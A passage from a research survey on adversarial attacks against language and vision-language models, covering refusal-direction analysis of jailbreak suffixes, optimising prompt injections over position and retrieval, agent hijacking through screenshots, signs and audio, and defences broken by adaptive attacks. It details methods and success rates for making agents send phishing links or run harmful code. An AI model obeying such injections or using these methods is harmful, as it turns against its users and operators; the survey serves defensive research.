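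$$v=\text{mean}(a_{\text{harmful}})-\text{mean}(a_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The vector $v$ is the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether this direction explains why a string made for one request works on others. They used 100 harmful requests and generated 10,000 strings each for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. For the two larger models, Vicuna and Llama 2, they had only 100 strings each. For every pair of request and string they computed the push,

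$$\Delta=\langle a_{\text{request}},v\rangle-\langle a_{\text{request+string}},v\rangle,$$

which is how far the string moves the activations away from refusal. They also measured how far it moves them in all other directions, and how strongly the request points towards refusal without any string.

An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.4 on Qwen, 2.5 on Llama 3.2 and 4.6 on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the push made almost no difference by itself but helped once the analysis included the other two quantities. Movement in the other directions was associated with success on all four models, so these attacks do more than avoid refusal. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a string would work on both.

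When Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward the push, its success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% in the best of six settings. This supports the idea that the push has a small causal role.

Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that the two accounts describe the same event, in which the string crowds out the request and so moves the template tokens away from refusal. This is plausible. Similarly, in images, a universal patch adds a large vector that favours its target class almost regardless of the picture.

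### Why places in a prompt are unequal

In a vision transformer, every tile can use information from every other tile, but in a chat model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A string placed before the request therefore has a third route to the reply, through the model's representation of the request. This may explain why Eddoubi and colleagues, who measured attention, found that successful prefixes don't dominate the late layers as suffixes do. The dominance score would also miss this route, because it attributes everything the request's tokens pass on to those tokens, including any change the prefix made to them. Blocking the three routes one at a time would show which of them matters, but neither study did this.

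Position encoding is another source of inequality. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use rotary encoding, in which the match between two tokens depends on their content and on the distance between them:

$$z_{ji}\propto q_j^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_i .$$

Here $q_j$ and $k_i$ are the query and key, and $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation set by the distance between their positions. Shifting the whole prompt leaves these distances unchanged, which resembles translation equivariance. But moving only the string changes its distance from the template tokens, which stay at the end.

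The template also gives some positions a special role. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that attacks placed after the marker that opens the assistant's turn were consistently more effective than strings at the end of the user's message, on both open and commercial models. According to the paper, the model treats such text as the start of its own answer rather than as an instruction to be evaluated. No part of a photograph has a comparable role, but an attacker can use this position only if the interface allows it.

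Dominance is the part of the explanation that applies to both patches and strings at the end of a prompt. In both cases, a small part of the input supplies most of what reaches the point where the model forms its output, and weakening that contribution weakens the attack. These strings most closely resemble patches that attack vision transformers, where attention can also reduce the contribution of the rest of the input.

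A patch can work anywhere in an image because the vision model applies the same filters everywhere and then takes an average that discards position. A chat model has no such average, and it starts its reply from one token at the end of the prompt. A string that overrides the rest of the input from one position may therefore fail in another.

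## What happens when text attacks are optimised over placement and context?

Attackers train image patches to work at many locations, but neither study of jailbreak placement trained its strings to work in many positions. This method has a fairly direct counterpart in text, and researchers have tried most of its parts, though mainly for prompt injection.

### The patch objective, rewritten for text

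Everything that Brown and colleagues averaged over to make their toaster patches has an equivalent in text:

| For a patch | For a string |
|---|---|
| photograph | the user's request, or the document around an injection |
| location in the photograph | slot |
| rotation and size | chunking, truncation and formatting |
| several classifiers | several language models |

The expected loss is then

$$\mathcal L(s)=-\,\mathbb E_{x,\,l,\,t,\,m}\Big[\log p_m\big(y^\star_x \mid t(I(s,x,l))\big)\Big].$$

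Each draw consists of a request or document $x$, a slot $l$ in it, a way $t$ of processing the text and a model $m$. The operator $I$ inserts the string $s$ into slot $l$, and $y^\star_x$ is the output the attacker wants for $x$. The attacker looks for the single string $s$ that minimises this average.

Brown and colleagues rotate the patch before pasting it into an intact photograph, but an application processes a document after the attacker has inserted the string. The transformation $t$ therefore acts on both the string and its surroundings, and can remove either.

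### What breaks in translation

The averaged gradient gives the direction for a small step in an image, but it can only shortlist token swaps, as in ordinary GCG. A swap that helps in six contexts may make the string fail in four others, so the attacker has to test each candidate swap in every context.

That means each added context takes much more computation. Optimising a patch over ten views takes ten forward and backward runs of the network per step. If a text attacker shortlists 500 swaps and tests each in ten contexts, one step takes 5,000 forward runs on top of the ten gradients. Placing the string in random slots adds more computation, because the model can't reuse its work on any text that comes after the string.

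Averaging over models is harder for text than for images. Image classifiers can all take the same pixels, but two language models may split the same text into different tokens. When they do, an attacker can still average the models' losses on a finished candidate, but can't add up their gradients token by token.

The worst problem is that the attack string can be cut. A chunker may split it across two chunks, or an application may drop the end of a long document. An image patch rotated by 20 degrees is still mostly intact, and its effect tends to fade gradually. But if a string is removed entirely, the model's output no longer depends on it, so that draw contributes nothing to the gradient. The optimisation therefore can't use that draw to find a way to avoid the cut, and attackers have had to deal with cutting by other means.

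### Many contexts, one place

Averaging over contexts is the oldest part of this work. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues introduced universal triggers, short token sequences that change a language model's output on almost any input. *TROPT* (2026) applies their scheme by drawing a small new batch of inputs at each step and averaging the loss over the batch. It combines this with GCG to make one trigger that gets prompt injections past a filter. The trigger is optimised on 50 injections and tested on 1,953 others, and it always goes at the end of the message.

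Triggers can work without being gibberish. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) restricted the search to sequences closer to natural phrases. The resulting triggers still cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy to as little as 4% on positive texts and 12% on negative ones.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied the idea to jailbreaks with a version of GCG that optimises one string over many requests. For the strings they tried on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they also summed the loss over several open models. The string again stayed at the end of the request.

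Later work has mostly made strings work on a wider range of requests. In *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025), training each string on five requests instead of one made the most successful strings over 10% more frequent. Other researchers have replaced the search with a generator, a model that learns to produce such strings. The generator in *SALSA* samples many different strings that work across requests.

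An injected string usually has text on both sides. Johnson and colleagues wrote their objective accordingly:

$$\min_s\ -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(y\mid \text{pre}_i \,\|\, s\,\|\,\text{post}_i\big),$$

where $\|$ joins texts together, $y$ is the action that the attacker wants, and $\text{pre}_i$ and $\text{post}_i$ are what comes before and after the string in context $i$. They made each context by cutting a web-page prompt in two at a place that the attacker would control. The formula would also cover random slots if the cut fell somewhere else in every context, but they used it to make strings for a known spot.

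### Training at random positions

Pasquini and colleagues did vary the position. In *Neural Exec* the attacker wraps a short trigger around the payload and hides the result in a guide text, an innocent passage on a subject that users are likely to ask about. The objective is

$$\max_{\Upsilon}\ \mathbb E_{a,\,\Sigma,\,g}\Big[P\big(G(a)\mid \Sigma(g\leftarrow\Upsilon(a))\big)\Big].$$

Here $a$ is a payload, $\Upsilon(a)$ is the payload with the trigger around it, $g$ is a guide text and $\Sigma$ is the application's prompt. The arrow means that the attacker inserts $\Upsilon(a)$ into $g$ at a random position, drawn anew each time. $G(a)$ is the model's reply to the payload alone. The attacker therefore looks for a trigger that makes the model give this reply whatever text surrounds the payload.

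Pasquini and colleagues drew prompts from about a million combinations of interchangeable parts, covering translation, summarisation, question answering and work on code. They drew payloads from a set of about 50,000 instructions. On 100 new pairs of prompt and payload, the triggers worked 91% of the time on average across four open models, at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten triggers. A trigger counted as working if the model carried out the payload, even if it also did its original task.

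This is the closest thing in text to the toaster patch, and it leaves the same question open. The 91% is an average over positions, so the trigger could still fail at some of them. Pasquini and colleagues also report no comparison with a trigger trained at one fixed position, so it's unclear how much the random placement contributed. The guide texts in the non-code prompts were single encyclopedia paragraphs, so the trigger's position varied within a paragraph rather than across a long document.

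A brief literature search found no study that optimises a single jailbreak string over random positions in the prompt. One may exist, but a plausible reason for a gap is that jailbreakers can choose where to put the string. Location invariance is more useful for prompt injection, where the attacker may not have that choice.

### When the chunker cuts the string

Many applications don't give the model whole documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software cuts documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks something, the system embeds the question too and passes on the chunks with the most similar vectors. For an injection that has to arrive whole, the chance of success is

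$$P(\text{whole})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{whole})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

The first factor is easy to estimate for a simple chunker that ignores content. Suppose it makes chunks of $c$ characters, each overlapping the next by $o$ characters. Ignoring the ends of the document, an attack of $n$ characters at a random position stays whole in at least one chunk with probability

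$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{c-n+1}{c-o}\right).$$

For an attack 150 characters long, this gives:

| Chunk size | No overlap | Overlap of 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40% | 67% |
| 500 | 70% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 95% |

If the overlap is at least as long as the attack, the attack always survives.

Real chunkers prefer to split at line breaks, and handwritten triggers often contain several. Pasquini and colleagues therefore banned the line-break token from the search, so that the trigger, payload and guide text form one continuous line. To account for the retriever, they added a term to the score GCG uses to choose among candidates, which penalises triggers that move the guide text's vector far from its original position. Neither measure uses the language model's gradient.

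They then simulated a retrieval system, with 500 runs for each trigger and setting. With chunks of 500 characters, a common default, the full armed payload reached the model's prompt 80% of the time. Smaller chunks lowered the rate because they split more attacks and left less guide text around the payload to help get the chunk retrieved. The penalty term helped most with small chunks. Handwritten triggers did worse, mainly because of their line breaks.

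The 80% figure measures only how often the injected text reached the model. If the model obeyed 91% of the text that reached it, the whole attack would work about 73% of the time, but the full attack wasn't tested at scale. A harmless payload on Pasquini's home page did work through the web search of HuggingChat, a public chat service, on the default model and the four others then available.

The simulation also favoured the attacker. The guide text was the paragraph that answered the user's question, and it competed with only a few unrelated paragraphs.

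*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) shows more clearly the damage from separating the trigger from the false answer. They planted documents containing false answers to 119 questions among more than 3,000 ordinary documents, each planted document with a trigger meant to raise its rank. When the trigger came directly before the false answer, 27% of replies gave only the false answer. When it came at the start of the document, 18% did, about the same as the 19% for documents with no trigger. (They describe the gain as typically a doubling, but their averages differ by a factor of 1.5.) A likely reason is that the chunker often puts the start of the document and the false answer in different chunks, so the trigger doesn't help the chunk with the false answer.

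Chunk size made little difference in their tests. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, found the same for plain instructions hidden in social-media pages. The attack success rate averaged about 25% without defences, and changing the chunk size from 256 to 512 or 768 moved it by at most 2.2 percentage points. Their chunks overlapped by 128, so any instruction shorter than that appeared whole in some chunk at every chunk size. De Stefano and colleagues also used overlapping chunks by default. Chunking is probably a serious obstacle only when the attack is long compared with the overlap or has parts that must stay together.

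### Getting past the retriever

Getting a malicious text retrieved looks much harder in a realistic collection. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They planted one malicious text for each of 100 user queries per collection. None of these texts ranked among the top five results without optimisation.

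Their remedy separates the two jobs. The attack fragment $a$ carries the instructions, and a prefix $x$ of about ten tokens exists only to get it retrieved. The attacker maximises

$$f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\|\,a)\big),$$

the similarity between the vectors that the embedding model $E$ gives to the query $q$ and to the planted text. The search needs no gradients. It samples many prefixes, keeps the best, and makes their tokens more likely in the next round. With five to ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five for nearly every query in seven of the collections. On the harder ones it took around 15 tokens to get above 80%. Size wasn't what made a collection hard. The attack failed more often where many honest documents closely matched the query.

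Chang and colleagues then optimised a prefix for the start of the planted text and moved it elsewhere, a test that is missing for jailbreak strings. On most of the embedding models, the prefix still got the text into the top five more than half the time at every position they tried. When they scattered its tokens at random through the text, success stayed above 80% on five models. OpenAI's embedding model was the exception. Its success rate fell from 80% with the prefix at the start to almost nothing at position 20, and to 6% with the tokens scattered.

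Movable strings exist in text and can arise without training on random positions. The likely reason is that many embedding models pool their tokens into one vector, so token order matters less. Pooling also makes patches movable on convolutional networks. Chang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's model encodes position more strongly, but a prefix optimised for the end of the text still succeeded against it 60% of the time.

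They also averaged over different wordings of the user's query. Rephrasing the query reduced a prefix's success by less than 10% on most collections, and optimising one prefix over several phrasings together restored it.

One test measured how often an e-mail agent built on GPT-4o retrieved a planted message and how often it followed it. The message told the agent to include a phishing link in the e-mails it sent. When the message began with a copy of the user's query, the agent retrieved it in 56% of runs and sent the link in 38%. With the optimised prefix, the agent retrieved the message every time and sent the link in 66% of runs. Assuming the agent never sent the link without retrieving the message, it followed about two thirds of the messages it retrieved in both cases, so the whole gain came from retrieval.

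### Where injected instructions work best

Planted text that reaches the model may not need optimised tokens. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a small Qwen model as it summarised long news documents. GCG succeeded on 63% of them, while simply stating the malicious instruction succeeded on 80%. Plain instructions planted in short question-answering texts also worked on larger models, in 31% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% on GPT-5 and 83% on Gemini 3 Pro. Most of what researchers know about the effect of an attack's position in long documents comes from plain sentences like these.

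The best place differs between studies. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in papers, CVs, code changes and e-mail threads of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The instructions worked better in the middle or at the end than at the front. In code review, the success rate rose from 53% at the front to 87% at the end, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 100 documents. He and colleagues also found that optimised tokens worked better late in long film reviews.

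*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a different pattern. The attack tries to get false content into an agent's long-term memory through a document, against a defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. These are the success rates for content meant to change the model's later behaviour:

| Position of the planted text | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| before the document | 6% | 3% |
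| a quarter of the way in | 61% | 8% |
| halfway | 58% | 8% |
| three quarters of the way in | 53% | 7% |
| after the document | 3% | 4% |

On Kimi, an attack that works more than half the time inside the document hardly works at either edge. Perhaps text at the edge is easier to recognise as an addition than text in the body, but the study doesn't test this. The defence, the models and the goal all differ from those in *LongPIBench*, and any of these differences could explain why the two studies disagree about the end of the document. An attacker who tested only the two ends, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with jailbreak strings, would have concluded that Kimi was nearly immune.

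When an agent works through many files, an attacker can also choose which one holds the injected instruction. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction fixed and moved it between 36 kinds of location, such as files and e-mails, in tasks long enough for the agent to read many of them. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. Documentation, unlike a data file, normally tells a programmer what to do. When an injection failed, it was usually because the agent ignored it rather than recognising and rejecting it.

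The pattern varied from agent to agent, and even advanced models couldn't reliably pick the best location when asked to play the attacker. Guo and colleagues therefore trained an attacking model by trial and error. It first learned what to write at a fixed location, then learned to choose the location as well, which raised its success further. The model writes and places a new injection for each task, so the method optimises location rather than making the attack location-invariant.

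An attacker who wanted invariance would have to choose which places to average over, and EOT provides no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives some idea of where real injections appear. Of the affected web pages it found, about 54% carried the injection in the HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and a browser never displays, and about 45% carried it in the page itself. *Neural Exec* trained its triggers inside paragraphs of prose and snippets of code, so its results provide little evidence about injections in headers.

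## What do image and audio attacks on language-model systems show?

Many language models now accept images or audio as well as text. An encoder turns the image or recording into vectors, which the language model processes along with the words of the prompt. An attacker can try to control the model's language output by changing pixels or sound waves in small steps, which is impossible with tokens.

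### Hijacking an agent through its screenshots

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that operate a Windows computer on a user's behalf. Such an agent works in a loop:

1. It takes a screenshot.
2. A program called a parser finds the buttons, icons and text, draws a numbered box around each, and lists them in words.
3. The agent resizes the marked-up picture to fit the model.
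4. A vision-language model receives the picture together with the user's request, the developer's instructions, a record of earlier steps and the parser's list. The text alone comes to several thousand tokens.
5. The model replies with a plan and some code, and the agent runs the code.

The attack is meant to make the model write a specific short program, whatever the user asks for. One of the two target programs fills the computer's memory with junk, and the other opens a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model reproduced the target program exactly.

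The attacker controls a single region, about a seventh of the screen, such as part of the wallpaper or the image in a social media post. Aichberger and colleagues also limited how far each pixel in it could move from a harmless original. Their "malicious image patch" is therefore a faint change confined to one region, a harder case than a patch whose pixels can take any value. In simplified form, they minimise

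$$\mathbb E_{p,\,s}\Big[-\log P\big(y\mid p,\ q(s+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the text input, $s$ the marked-up screenshot, $\delta$ the change (zero outside the region), $q$ the resizing and $y$ the program. This is EOT with prompts and screens in place of rotations. They used 12 tasks and 12 screens, and each step averaged over eight random pairs.

Gradients can't pass through the parser and don't always pass through the resizing, so the researchers replaced the resizing with a smooth approximation. To handle the parser, they ran it beforehand and chose a region where it drew no boxes. They checked regularly whether their changes had made the parser draw a box there, and it never did.

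The table compares patches optimised for one pair of prompt and screen with patches optimised for all the pairs. The model always picked its most probable token.

| Setting and program | One pair: new prompts | One pair: new screens | All pairs: new prompts and screens | All pairs: new parser as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, memory | 91% | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| Wallpaper, website | 78% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
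| Post, memory | 57% | 0% | 100% | 62% |
| Post, website | 100% | 0% | 100% | 98% |

When the model sampled its tokens at random, as chat software often does, the patches optimised for all pairs still worked on 75% to 90% of new prompts and screens. With the new parser, they worked on 24% to 71%.

The column of zeros is striking because the patch hadn't moved. Only the icons or posts around it had changed, which changed the parser's boxes and list. The patch that Karmon and colleagues fitted to one photograph similarly depended on its surroundings. Here, averaging over a dozen screens was enough to fix the problem, at least for new screens of the same kind.

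In every test, though, the patch stayed in the centre of the desktop or in the first post of the feed. The results therefore show that one patch can work in many contexts, but leave open whether it can work at many positions on the screen. In real use, a post can appear anywhere on the screen as the feed scrolls.

Aichberger and colleagues also tested the patches in the middle of a task. They asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on the site, which took up to ten steps to reach, and then placed the patch in prepared screenshots. On new screens, the patch worked 67% of the time for one program and 42% for the other.

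Changing the model was a much bigger obstacle. One patch optimised on three Llama vision models together worked at least 90% of the time on those three but failed on a fourth model from the same family. An attacker would need to know roughly which model the victim's agent runs on.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) had earlier used a moving patch to attack LLaVA, a vision-language model built on Llama 2. They placed the patch at a new random location in every training image and also tested it at random locations. As with the toaster sticker, their success rate is therefore an average over locations.

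### Signs and patches aimed at robots

Some robots and experimental driving systems use vision-language models to decide what to do, and attackers can target these models with ordinary writing. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed readable signs to attack these models in three simulated tasks. A drone had to choose an empty roof to land on, a second drone had to find a missing police car, and a self-driving car had to stop for pedestrians.

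The attack had no access to the models' gradients. A language model proposed short commands, using feedback on which earlier ones had failed, and a random search then chose the wording and colours that worked on the most pictures of the scene. Colour could decide the outcome, as when a sign reading "Proceed" failed to move the car in one colour scheme but succeeded in another.

These results are for pictures that the search hadn't used. The columns without a sign show how often the model made the attacker's choice anyway.

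| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

On GPT-4o, the signs worked about as well on new pictures as on the ones used in the search. On InternVL, a smaller open model, the gain in the driving task was only 18 points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool because it reads text in pictures better. They also printed signs for a small robotic car with a camera, and the best of these attacks succeeded at least 87% of the time.

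A sign like this is closer to a plain-language prompt injection than to the toaster sticker. It reaches the model through a camera, but it works because the model reads the words and follows them. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies the same weakness in robot arms, using notes left in the workspace. These attacks show that a model may follow instructions written on anything in view, but they provide little evidence of what optimising pixels can achieve.

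Other researchers do optimise the pixels, in attacks on vision-language-action models, which take a camera picture and an instruction and output a robot's movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a single patch, optimised over many camera views, that is meant to steer the robot to a chosen action whenever the patch is visible. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues gave the attacker only the opening moments of a task. From those frames they made one fixed patch, which significantly reduced the robot's success over the rest of the task, both in simulation and on real robots. They used the model's attention maps to choose where to put the patch, so this attack is location-optimised.

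In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker reuses the same patch and chooses which object the robot should fail to handle by where they place it. The patch has to work in many places, but its effect is meant to depend on its location. The paper tests the attack on five robot control models and reports that it transfers to models the attacker has no access to.

### Sounds that start at an unknown time

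A recording is a sequence of numbers, so an attack can move along it in only one dimension, as in text. The attack's location is its start time. But each number can change slightly, as a pixel can.

Early universal attacks on speech systems usually had to line up exactly with the speech, as *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) points out. AdvPulse, from 2020, removed this requirement with a sound of less than a second that can start at any moment. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, describe what the speech system receives in an attack of this earlier kind as

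$$x(t)+\delta(t-\tau),$$

where $x$ is the speech, $\delta$ the attacking sound and $\tau$ its delay. Optimising for the average over random delays is the direct counterpart of pasting a patch at random locations, except that the sound mixes with the speech instead of replacing it. *AudioFool* (2023) takes another route and designs signals whose mix of frequencies stays constant over time, so that a shift makes little difference. Both approaches target speech recognition, and the developers of AdvPulse tested it only on systems that identify speakers or ten spoken commands.

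Attacks on larger models tend to play the sound just before or after the user speaks, so that the two don't overlap. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make a voice assistant answer an ordinary question with a fixed, rude refusal. Their sound followed the question after a random delay of up to 100 milliseconds. They tested 11 delays across that range on one model, Qwen-Audio, and the success rate stayed close to 100% at each. This kind of position-by-position measurement is missing for jailbreak strings.

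The range is short compared with the questions, which average nearly seven seconds. Still, at 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech models, it contains 1,600 possible starting points. In this version of the attack, the recording also includes a plainly spoken instruction to ignore the question. That instruction alone probably doesn't explain the result, because such recordings failed every time the researchers played them through a loudspeaker, unless the training had included simulated room echo. With echo in the training, they worked in at least one of ten tries for 70% or 100% of questions, depending on where the loudspeakers stood.

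Liu, Innuganti and Yan allowed much more freedom in timing. Their sound lasts about a second and comes before the speech. During training, they added a random silence of up to two seconds on either side of it. Played through a loudspeaker, the sound put a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript 91.5% of the time. A second version replaced the whole transcript 89.5% of the time by making the model write the attacker's sentence and then the token that ends a transcript. The sound could do worse at some start times than these averages suggest, and neither this attack nor *AudioJailbreak* moves the sound into the middle of the speech.

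As with screens, a sound has to be trained on varied contexts to work in new ones. When Chen, Song and colleagues trained a sound on a single question, it almost never worked on others. Averaging over five random questions at each training step raised its success rate to at least 73%.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid their attack in a recording that the user asks the model about. They trained it on 100 instructions and tested it on 100 others. Across 13 models, it succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. On one model, recordings trained on a single context succeeded in 18% to 65% of new contexts, compared with over 77% for recordings trained on many. Rewarding attention to the attacked recording helped further, as it did for Ben-Tov and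 colleagues' text strings.

They tested whether the attack weakens in longer recordings, but didn't vary the start time. When they changed only a 15-second stretch, success fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Doubling the stretch raised it to 89%.

### Is discreteness what makes text hard?

Some of the 13 models turn sound into discrete tokens before the language model receives it. Attacking these models comes close to testing the effect of discreteness, because the language model gets the same kind of input as it does from text. The attacker still changes the sound wave in small steps, but a change affects the language model only if it alters the tokens.

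Gradients can't pass through the choice of a single audio token, so Chen, Wang and colleagues approximated them. They treated each choice as a weighted mixture of all the audio tokens when computing gradients, but used the real choice when running the model. The attack worked about as well on two models with more than 16,300 audio tokens each as on models without audio tokens. On SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000, it succeeded 15% to 42% of the time. The researchers attribute the drop to the small vocabulary, which allows the attacker fewer fine adjustments.

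This suggests that discrete input isn't a barrier if the attacker can change it through something continuous. But this is one weak result on one model, and SpeechGPT differs from the others in more than its vocabulary. Vocabulary size also can't explain why text is hard to attack, since text models usually have tens of thousands of tokens. Text has no underlying sound wave in which a small change leads smoothly from one token towards another.

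Bailey and colleagues compared image and text attacks more directly by giving GCG the same language model and goals as their image attacks. They also gave it 32 tokens, which they describe as the number LLaVA makes from one image. The images did better, and the best of them produced the attacker's exact sentence every time. But an image can set those 32 inputs to far more values than text can, so the comparison doesn't show whether GCG did worse because text can't be changed in small steps or because it had fewer inputs to choose from.

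The amount of input matters too. Against one model without audio tokens, Chen, Wang and colleagues got success rates of at least 63% with clips of 7.5 seconds and at least 75% with clips of 10 seconds. A typical GCG string has only about 20 tokens.

Even so, the image and audio results show that neither open-ended output nor one-dimensional input is enough to explain why text is difficult. EOT can control open-ended language, down to an exact 52-token program, and it can do so when the input has only one dimension. Discreteness remains a leading explanation. Position in the prompt is another, because none of these attacks varies its position within the user's text. To separate the two, a researcher could train two attacks at the same random prompt positions in the same model, one made of real tokens and the other of vectors free to take any value. If the free vectors worked in every position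 and the tokens didn't, discreteness would be the cause.

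## Which defences fail once the attacker plans for them?

Nine new defences for image classifiers appeared at one machine-learning conference in 2018. Each was supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked all nine with methods fitted to each defence, and broke six completely and one partly.

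All seven defences made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. Some used a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values or cleaning the picture with a second program. An attacker can run this step as normal but, when computing the gradient, treat it as if it left the picture unchanged. This works because the processed picture $g(x)$ is close to the original $x$, so a change that makes the classifier misread one usually makes it misread the other.

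One defence recoded each pixel as a row of ones and zeros and trained the classifier on attacks against that code. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. Similar training without the recoding gave about 50%, so the recoding made the classifier less robust.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence has only spoiled the gradient. For example, an attack without access to the model may do better than one with full access, or an attack may still fail when it can change the pixels without limit. They also ask every defender to test against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is final. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

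### Random transformations

One of the broken defences randomly resized each picture and placed it at a random position on a blank background, with about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its developers had attacked it using a small fixed set of these combinations, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible".

EOT doesn't need to try every combination. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at each step and averaged the gradients, which cut accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. The defence developers' own attack had the same weakness as the cat picture optimised for five fixed zooms, which failed at the zooms in between.

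The distribution here covers the transformations the defence might apply, whereas for the 3D-printed turtle it covered changes in camera and lighting. The attacker has to know this distribution but not which transformation the defence will draw next. Randomness therefore protects a classifier only if no single altered image fools it under most draws. The defender can't make the transformations very disruptive, because the classifier still has to recognise ordinary pictures.

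According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), checks for spoiled gradients have become a requirement in research on randomised defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) still describes most random defences as easy to break by averaging over their randomness, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a poorly tuned EOT attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is.

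### Cleaning the patch out of the picture

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found the same problem in two defences against patches. Digital Watermarking looks for a dense region of pixels that strongly affect the classifier's loss, and masks it. Local Gradient Smoothing relies on the sharp changes between neighbouring pixels in a typical patch. It computes

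$$\hat{x}=x\odot(1-\lambda\, g(x)),$$

where $g(x)$ is large at pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The effect is to darken the busiest parts of the picture.

Chiang and colleagues first ran an ordinary attack that ignored the cleaning step, then one that included it. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Patch size in pixels | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, attack includes it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack includes it |
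|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The smallest patch covered about 2% of the picture, and the attacker could place patches only in the corners. Being able to place them anywhere could only have helped the attack. These results led Chiang and colleagues to develop the first certified defence against patches.

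Cleaning seems to work better in a more recent benchmark, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 defences on patches that hide people from detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 31%. The nine defences without a certificate raised it to between 56% and 77%, and Local Gradient Smoothing reached 72%. The researchers then printed 30 patches and took 540 frames at different distances, angles and light levels. Local Gradient Smoothing and a patch finder called NAPGuard effectively removed the printed patches.

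Zheng and colleagues optimised the patches against the detectors alone, so the printed test measures how well cleaning works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Even against these non-adaptive attacks, the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on.

In a separate adaptive test, an attacker could easily get past the smoothing by also optimising the patch to be smooth. PAD, which finds patches with a large image-segmentation model, stayed fairly robust, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the attacker's difficulty in getting useful gradients through that model. They give a similar reason for DIFFender, which also held up and whose cleaning model is random. Since 2018, these explanations should worry a defender, because hard-to-follow gradients and randomness are what made the earlier defences look strong. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image,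 and in the printed test it often mistook people for patches.

Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, have a better reason to hold up. Zmask checks for unusually strong activity inside the network and Jedi for unusually disordered pixels, and an attacker who suppresses either property also weakens the patch. However, neither defence was among the best at restoring detection in the ordinary tests.

### Training on well-placed patches

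Another defence is to train the classifier on attacks. In their 2020 work on location-optimised patches, Rao and colleagues trained classifiers on batches that were half clean pictures and half pictures with adversarial patches optimised against the current classifier. They then attacked the trained classifiers by searching over both the patch's pixels and its location. The table gives the error rates under that attack.

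| Training pictures included | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| no patches | 100% | 98.8% |
| patches of random pixels | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| adversarial patches in one fixed place | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| adversarial patches in random places | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| adversarial patches in places found by search | 45.1% | 10.6% |

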